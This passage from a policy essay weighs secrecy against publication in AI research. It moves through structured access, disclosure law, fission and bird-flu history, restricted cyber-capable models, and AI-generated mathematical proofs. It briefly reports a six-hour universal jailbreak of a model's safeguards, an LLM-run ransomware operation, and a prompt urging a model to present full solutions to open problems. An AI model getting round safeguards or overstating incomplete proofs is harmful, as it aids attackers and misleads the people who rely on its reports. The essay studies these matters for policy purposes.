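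The team worked with four DNA companies on repairs, according to Horvitz in *The Paraphrase Project*. It then published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025. The team publicly disclosed that open-source AI tools had exposed a weakness and that the repairs had greatly improved detection, but it withheld the details that would help someone repeat the work.

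The Tech (2025) reports that Science had rejected the first version because its description was too vague for others to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to keep the wrong people from replicating the work. His solution was to endow a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to set several levels of access, judge whether each applicant has a legitimate need for the material, and decide how much to share with them. Science had never published a paper on such terms.

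This meets some of the EFF's complaints about GPT-2. Here, companies were able to repair the weakness and did so before the public heard of it. An outside body also handles requests, so Microsoft cannot simply turn away a critic. The body is not entirely independent, though, because Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists an IBBIS employee, Tessa Alexanian, among the contributors. She knows the material well enough to judge the risks, but an applicant trying to prove the paper wrong might prefer a reviewer who had not contributed to it.

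### What the law requires

In all these schemes, the people who hold the research decide to share it, but legislators have begun to require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

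Under California's SB 53, a developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. California therefore accepts commercial reasons for secrecy but requires companies to acknowledge the secrecy. If a company justified a redaction by citing safety and competition together, as OpenAI did when it withheld details from its GPT-4 report, the justification would be weak.

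Developers disclose some information only to the authorities. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public-records law.

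SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. The protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who found the same danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires more disclosure to regulators than California does, and less to the public. Signatories send the European AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports, along with reports of serious incidents. They publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive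 commercial information, and the passage on these summaries does not require them to explain what they removed. The code treats freedom from retaliation as one sign of a healthy safety culture, and the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law on frameworks, model reports and redactions, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

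### Insiders, impostors and leaks

Sharing research only with selected people tends to favour those the selectors already know. According to VentureBeat, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar made this complaint about GPT-2, arguing that withholding the model hurt researchers with the least access and did little to stop malicious people from reproducing it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that structured access could deepen inequalities among researchers and recommends standard rules for granting it. The newcomers in the study of engineered mice are a further reason for concern.

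People who get access may be afraid to lose it, since a developer might stop working with an auditor who embarrasses it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggests that a neutral board choose who sees a model early. This would help, although IBBIS shows how hard it is to find experts who are unconnected with the work.

Shevlane considers the related objection that structured access concentrates power in developers. He answers that publishing a model lets everyone use it without giving anyone a say in how others use it. If police forces and employers can exploit a surveillance tool better than the people they watch, free access may even widen the gap in power between them. He concedes that developers may be poor judges of who deserves access, and suggests that governments or independent bodies set the rules. Until they do, the objection holds, because a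 company's customers have no vote on who gets access.

Vetting can also fail, because a gatekeeper can check an applicant's name and employer but not what the applicant will do next year. If each recipient of a secret file independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. A developer can limit the number of recipients, but then fewer people will look for its mistakes. Structured access eases this conflict for models, because the developer can revoke an impostor's account.

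A model's weights can leak even when its developer offers it only through a hosted service. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, this way, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Defenders of limited disclosure can reply that temporary secrecy can be enough if people use the time to prepare. The DNA companies needed secrecy only until they had updated their software. OpenAI had no similar fix to make before GPT-2 became available, and could only hope that people would become more suspicious of what they read.

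## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use several factors to judge whether publishing a finding helps the people who would misuse it more than the people who would guard against misuse. One factor is whether a fix exists, as it did for the DNA companies but not for GPT-2. For each side, they consider what publication adds to what those people would know and could do anyway.

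Their framework mainly covers intentional misuse and leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and better science. A result might therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Publication helps attackers little if they would soon have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe think people overestimate this possibility. A government that spreads disinformation may well employ researchers who could build a text generator, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and fewer computers. The benefit to attackers also depends on what a paper contains. Many groups could rebuild a model from a published description, but few of them could have come up with the original idea.

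Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision, because everyone in a field can use it to justify publishing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is a sensible way to choose a common rule, but it is less useful to a laboratory that knows its rivals will publish next week regardless, which is the situation behind the unilateralist's curse.

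Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a laboratory, money and years of practice. Defensive research can help attackers too, since the design of a detector may show them how to avoid it.

The attackers who gain most are thus those in the middle of the skill range, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". They can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Who falls into that zone depends on what the developer releases. A new insight helps advanced groups that had nearly reached it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper. Model weights help anyone who cannot afford to train a model.

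### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know what a publication would tell them. A public warning is redundant if a technology has one obvious misuse, but it can be very valuable if it reveals one hidden flaw among many. Large technology companies employ so many AI researchers that they may be more likely than anyone else to discover what they need to defend their own platforms.

The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will work on a solution after publication, and whether one exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or it may be fundamental to how the system works. Some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.

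Finally, the solution has to spread. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the code once, whereas a better lock protects only the buildings whose owners install it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who used similar reasoning to explain why programmers publish source code but armies do not publish maps of their minefields. Strangers who read the code find and correct mistakes, but an army would learn very little from strangers who studied its map.

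### Why software flaws are a poor guide

In 2019 AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments for publication from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and released the code because it thought malicious people could easily build their own and defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2, and one of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the common practice of waiting a month or so before disclosing software flaws. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, had criticised OpenAI on the grounds that such models were not dangerous, but when his team released one, he said their danger was a reason for openness.

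These arguments work well for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects users less.

Other weaknesses cannot be patched. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a flaw in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following the customs of computer security, but building owners could not fix their locks with a software update. Publication favors attackers even more in the case of nuclear weapons, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

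Shevlane and Dafoe argue that attacks that use AI often exploit social habits, which can be as hard to replace as locks. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Their victims relied on recognising people by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software might detect the fake, but somebody would have to monitor private calls and deal with the false alarms. Publishing a detector can also help attackers. Grover's developers found that when they used their detector to remove the generated text it recognised, the remaining text was harder to detect.

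"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. The paper reasons from examples and does not measure any of the factors in its framework, so a reader who expects society to adapt quickly to fakes could reach a milder conclusion with the same framework.

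### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory discovers a weakness that attackers would find on their own in six months and could then exploit for a year before anyone noticed. In one version, the manufacturer can write and distribute a patch within two months of hearing about the weakness. In the other, the only defence is to replace the equipment, which owners are already doing and will finish in three years. The table shows how long, in months, attackers could exploit the weakness.

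| What the laboratory does | Patch takes two months | Replacement takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 2 | 36 |
| Tells only the manufacturer | 0 | 30 |
| Tells nobody | 14 | 30 |

Silence is the worst choice when a patch is quick to make, because attackers can use the flaw unnoticed for a year and then for two more months while the manufacturer prepares the patch. When the defence takes three years, publishing is worst, because it gives attackers six extra months and the owners can't do anything useful with the warning. In both cases, telling only the manufacturer is at least as good as the alternatives, as long as the manufacturer can keep a secret.

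The result also depends on the other factors. Publication reaches attackers who could never have found the weakness themselves. If that triples the harm done each month, publishing at once does as much harm as 6 ordinary months in the first version, where there is a patch, and 108 in the second, where there isn't. Publishing is then still better than silence in the first version but far worse in the second. If publicity instead leaves the monthly harm unchanged but persuades owners to finish replacing the equipment in one year, publishing leads to 12 months of exposure and silence to 30. If attackers would have found the weakness within a month anyway, secrecy prevents at most one month of exposure out of 36.

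### Fission research, 1939–40

Nuclear physicists had to decide whether to publish with no prospect of a defence. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, published evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. In February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists keep results on this question to themselves. He also persuaded Enrico Fermi and others in the United States to hold back papers for a time.

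The first attempt at secrecy failed because one capable group, Joliot-Curie's in Paris, declined to join. In March it reported in *Nature* that fission released extra neutrons, and the Americans then gave up and published too. In April the Paris group estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about the possibility of a new explosive.

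A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, arranged for journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to delay publishing the sensitive ones. Fermi and Szilard withheld measurements showing that pure graphite was suitable for a reactor. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project came to depend on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany, but secrecy plausibly denied it a result that it failed to discover for itself.

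Withholding fission research also gave the Soviet Union a clue to the American bomb project. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that foreign journals no longer carried papers on fission or the names of the leading researchers. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research, so his letter was only one influence on the decision to start the programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949.

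Breit's committee kept the details of the research secret, but the disappearance of papers from the journals revealed that the work was important. A steady supply of dull papers might have hidden its importance, but scientists would have had to deceive their colleagues as well as keep quiet. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject also risks revealing that the subject is important.

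### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a substitute for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. That December a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended, for the first time, that journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

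Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012 for about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. The American board changed its advice in March, after seeing revised papers and hearing that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

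Nobody is known to have misused either paper. This is limited support for publication, because an attacker would have needed a specialised laboratory and considerable skill, and because one outcome is little evidence about a danger that was always unlikely in any given year. The benefits were real but hard to measure. American health officials compiled a list of mutations to look for in wild viruses, although a mutation that matters in one strain may not matter in another.

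Shevlane and Dafoe's factors give a mixed result in this case. Few people could apply the research, which favours publication. But if someone had succeeded in applying it, defenders could have done little with a warning, because the world could not have produced and distributed enough vaccine in a few weeks. The board's first recommendation might have suited both facts if a body like the one that now controls access to Microsoft's protein-design data had existed in 2012.

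### Deadlines for software patches

Computer security researchers argued for years about responsible disclosure, the practice that OpenAI invoked for GPT-2. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how supporters of full disclosure wanted publicity to force manufacturers to act, while manufacturers and emergency response teams preferred a private warning.

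Most of the industry now combines secrecy and disclosure by giving a private warning with a deadline for publication. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the usual convention as publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

There is some evidence that the threat of publicity makes manufacturers fix flaws faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues studied reports from a US emergency response centre and found that a manufacturer became nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. Project Zero, a Google team that gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, reported that fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, compared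 with about 80 in 2018. Google had no comparison group without a deadline, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the improvement.

A deadline gives a manufacturer a reason to repair flaws quickly, but the manufacturer still has only so many programmers. That limit became important in 2026, when AI models began to find flaws faster than people could repair them.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

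In April 2026 two companies with similar models made different decisions about them. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to look for flaws in their own systems, as would more than 40 others that maintain important software. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company argued that other developers would soon have similar models and that defenders needed a head start.

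OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks later. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, though it seemed slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a complete attack. OpenAI relied on what Shevlane would call structured access. The ordinary version was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, and vetted security professionals could get a more permissive one. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that safeguards still blocked even some of these vetted users from activities such as stealing passwords.

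This plan works only if the safeguards hold. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final version. Anthropic's restriction had a similar weakness because it depended on keeping outsiders away from the model. Transformer cited a leak involving Mythos that same week as a sign that the company's security was inadequate.

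#### What defenders did with the time

Companies with early access to Mythos used it to find many security flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. In October, Anthropic claimed that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) says this figure came from a survey of some of those partners.

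Volunteers who maintain open-source software did less well. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to them and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower figure from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The counts may differ because Anthropic hides most details of a flaw in the ledger until the flaw's disclosure period ends.

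Some of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 he had received and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic had warned in May that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

These figures make it harder to treat software flaws as the easy cases. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and quick repair favours disclosure. But maintainers had produced only about 90 known patches a month since April. At that rate they would need roughly four years to deal with the other 4,458 flaws. The true backlog is probably smaller, since many reports are minor or mistaken and some patches go unannounced. Even so, a flaw that takes two weeks to repair can stay unpatched for years if it is far enough down the queue. People who depend on that software are then closer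 to the second column of the worked example than to the first.

Attackers seem to have exploited few of the flaws that have become public. The Hacker News cites an analysis by Garrity, who found that attackers had used 2 of 300 flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic or its partners. Careful disclosure may partly explain this, but many of the flaws may not have been worth exploiting.

#### Whether the restriction was necessary

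In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details that would settle the matter. If he is right, the restriction kept little from attackers. Anthropic conceded in May that publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws, but it said Mythos was better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. AISI's results give Anthropic's claim some support, because Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

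Mythos's lead was still short. By May, GPT-5.5 was already publicly available and close to Mythos on most benchmarks for that skill, as The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them* points out. Anthropic's restriction delayed access to a comparable ability by about two weeks for anyone who could get around OpenAI's safeguards, and by longer for everyone else.

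OpenAI's decision is harder to judge because it is rarely clear which model helped with an attack. Happe and colleagues describe the first recorded ransomware operation run entirely by a language model, in July 2026, and another case in which someone used an open-source tool to hack Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. They expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, since agents reduce the cost of an attack and the skill it requires. But neither case shows that GPT-5.5's safeguards failed, or that withholding the model from the public would have prevented anything.

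The two companies' policies have since become more alike. In June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply. The Hacker News reports a test of these levels on 50 tasks with another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for people with the lowest level of vetted access. At the next level, no tasks were blocked and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. The test shows that the levels differ as intended, but not how well the lower ones would withstand an expert who spent six hours attacking them.

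### How long a withheld capability stays exclusive

Open-weight models do more to end a developer's exclusive access to a capability than a rival's safeguarded model does, because no developer can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long withholding delays unrestricted access.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scores about where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. In April, DeepSeek said that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders in general ability. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* quotes Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic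 team that tests models for dangerous abilities, as saying that people should prepare for advanced cyber abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months".

If Epoch's lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been due in October or early November 2026. The real date could be later, because a single index can miss the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. In late October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". He took this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The timing matches that estimate, but it doesn't show that open-weight models were responsible, because defenders with restricted models were also finding and disclosing flaws in record numbers. Lambert thought the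 strain on emergency responders might mean that the system was working.

In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated company network with strong defences in every run they completed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run with the newer Astra model took about 15 hours and cost $168. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network in real time, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

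With a lag of six or seven months, people who want no safeguards could have a comparable open-weight model around the middle of 2027. A run costs $168, so few of them would lack the money or skill to use it. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe could still expect attackers' limited abilities to provide some protection, but much of that protection would be gone. Each new generation of models gives defenders about another six months to prepare, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software will probably enter the next generation with thousands of unfixed flaws from the last.

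## What secrecy does to the detection of errors

Secrecy may also hide a developer's mistakes. If Mill and Popper were right about criticism, withheld research should contain errors that its makers missed and outsiders would have found. Mathematics is a better test of this than most AI research, because a proof either works or does not, while in most AI research nobody knows the right answer. In autumn 2026 AI companies and their staff published some proofs in full and some in part, and only announced others.

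| 2026 | Claim | Public at once | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI: the Navier–Stokes problem | A paper and a Lean proof | The model |
| 21 September | OpenAI: more than 100 other open problems | Only the claim | The results, until 6 October |
| 6 October | OpenAI: results on 372 problems | 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs | The model, its name and the prompts |
| 26 October | OpenAI: the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The model's output | The model |
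| 26 October | OpenAI: part of the Yang–Mills problem | Only the claim | The Lean proof for two weeks, the written proof for about a month |
| 20 November | An Anthropic mathematician: the Riemann hypothesis | A Lean proof | The written draft and the version of Claude |

### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. After OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes argument, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone could then repeat the check without having to trust OpenAI on the mathematics.

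Four weeks later, an outside team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but no computer has checked the paper's argument, which mathematicians had spent a month trying to follow.

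Hansen's team could compare the two versions only because OpenAI had published both. The case therefore supports openness, but it also shows that publication does not guarantee quick detection. The mismatch took four weeks to emerge, even though the proof was one of the most closely watched in the world.

Lean could not settle the dispute over credit either. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a related problem, accused OpenAI of copying his unusual approach. OpenAI denies having seen his work but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from his and his collaborator's use of its products helped improve its models. An outsider would need the company's internal records to check this.

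### What mathematicians asked for

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint letter saying that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned" (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). They wrote that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which takes time and depends on people working together.

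The medallists objected to haste more than to secrecy, and a correct public proof that nobody understood would not have satisfied them. But haste also makes errors harder to catch, because mathematicians often discover a gap in an argument when they try to explain it to someone else.

A vague claim is also harder to correct than a specific one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, objected right away. The model had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed, and the researchers admitted their mistake. But when OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had solved more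 than 100 open problems, it did not name them, so for 15 days nobody could check whether solutions had already been published, as Bloom had done.

The same announcement introduced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and they set up an independent one instead. Its members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that they had signed nothing to limit what they say in public, apart from "obvious confidentiality requirements".

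AGMAI asked mathematicians for advice and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If they continue anyway, it recommends that they release significant results as soon as possible. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company should search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, have a model rewrite the proof in readable form, and help pay for the work of understanding it. Existing nonprofit institutions, rather than the company, should decide who gets the money.

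AGMAI also asked for information that would help readers judge a proof. OpenAI said its October release followed the group's guidelines, but it followed them only partly.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own repository on GitHub and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | It did neither |
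| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | It gave an average, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | It did so for fewer than half of the main results |
| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | It gave overall figures, with roughly 4,000 problems attempted, but did not publish the failures |

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* both report that OpenAI published the results without the prompts, but thezvi quotes a line in which the company told the model to present a full solution even if a problem was open. That instruction might lead a model to present a flawed argument as complete, so the rest of the prompt would help anyone looking for mistakes.

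### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. The company revised 14 more, bringing the share withdrawn or corrected to about 2.4%.

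Accounts differ over who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If outsiders found it, publication exposed within a day an error the company had missed in private. If OpenAI's staff found it, they could have caught it before the release by waiting one more day, so the case supports checking first.

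Thezvi argues that OpenAI must have checked the proofs well, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, which suggests that machine checking, at least, had worked. But Thezvi's argument holds only if people have read the other manuscripts. Suppose 400 manuscripts without Lean proofs contain 40 serious errors, and specialists have read one in ten of the manuscripts closely. They would have found about four errors, leaving about 36 undetected.

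Reading all the manuscripts will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

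Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have given mathematicians fewer to read to start with and a reason to trust them. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, calling the release of so many files at once a demonstration of power. The case for openness has a limit, because publication helps to find errors only if enough qualified people have time to read what comes out, and a company with a fast enough model can produce proofs faster than they can read them.

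### The Yang–Mills committee

With Yang–Mills, OpenAI took almost the opposite course. Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists, meaning that it is consistent without simplifying approximations, and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said it had proved existence.

OpenAI's model produced a written proof on 9 September and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to a statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but gave the 1,147-page proof to only five physicists. *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), in Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that one of the five, the Nobel laureate David Gross, chose the other four: Michael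 Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Its members later explained that they had neither expected nor asked for the claim, and thought they had a responsibility to check it carefully first. Their worry was reasonable, because a wrong proof released under their names might have misled many people, and OpenAI had just had to withdraw three manuscripts.

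AGMAI called for immediate release. A commenter on Woit's blog pointed out that OpenAI had already publicised the doubtful claim, so the physicists were not keeping it from spreading. They were withholding only the evidence that could have refuted it, as if a preprint server had posted an extraordinary title and abstract without the paper.

Five is also a small number of readers for a proof of that length, and Woit thought only Jaffe was an expert in the rigorous construction of such theories. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake, five readers will catch it 41% of the time and fifty more than 99% of the time. Real readers share blind spots, so fifty would do less well than that. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here it is a reason for openness.

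On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. It had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, and it published that code. It withheld the written proof, which its members said they did not claim to understand fully. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* noted that nobody had given a reason for withholding it. Outsiders had only one of the two versions, so they could not yet do for Yang–Mills what Hansen's team had done for Navier–Stokes.

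Nobody could properly argue about OpenAI's claim until the Lean code came out. Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes proofs that a limiting theory exists if too little is known about its properties, and that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. The committee judged that the model had solved the existence part. Jaffe, a committee member, wrote the official description with Witten, who called the proof a "very important milestone". Woit is a fierce critic of OpenAI and may be wrong.

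The committee relented later in November and released the rest, including two results beyond the Millennium problem. OpenAI had called one of them "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of the known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objected that this result has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles their mass. If he is right, secrecy kept outsiders from challenging an exaggerated description for a month. Critics of the Yang–Mills work dispute what OpenAI proved, but nobody has reported an invalid step in the proof itself.

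Physicists also complained about access. The week before the announcement, a research institute in Santa Barbara held a workshop on AI and particle physics. Woit assumed that some people there knew about OpenAI's results but could not discuss them. A commenter on his blog objected that the workshop was invitation-only and its participant list secret, and feared that the field was shrinking to a small group of insiders. This could make errors harder to find if the insiders, like auditors, fear losing access.

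But openness did not ensure that work was checked here either. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster, had been posting their own work on Yang–Mills publicly. It included a claimed existence proof tens of thousands of pages long, which Woit called useless because nobody had checked it.

### Why a machine-checked proof is a special case

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 175,000 files. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that an early written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he did not want to publish a "massive unreadable travesty of slop". Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old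 maths mystery* reports that he admitted he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof.

Even the proof's discoverer could not fully explain it, and he did not say which version of Claude he had used. But Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that within about a day, Sutherland had checked the code on his own computer and seen verifications by at least three other mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

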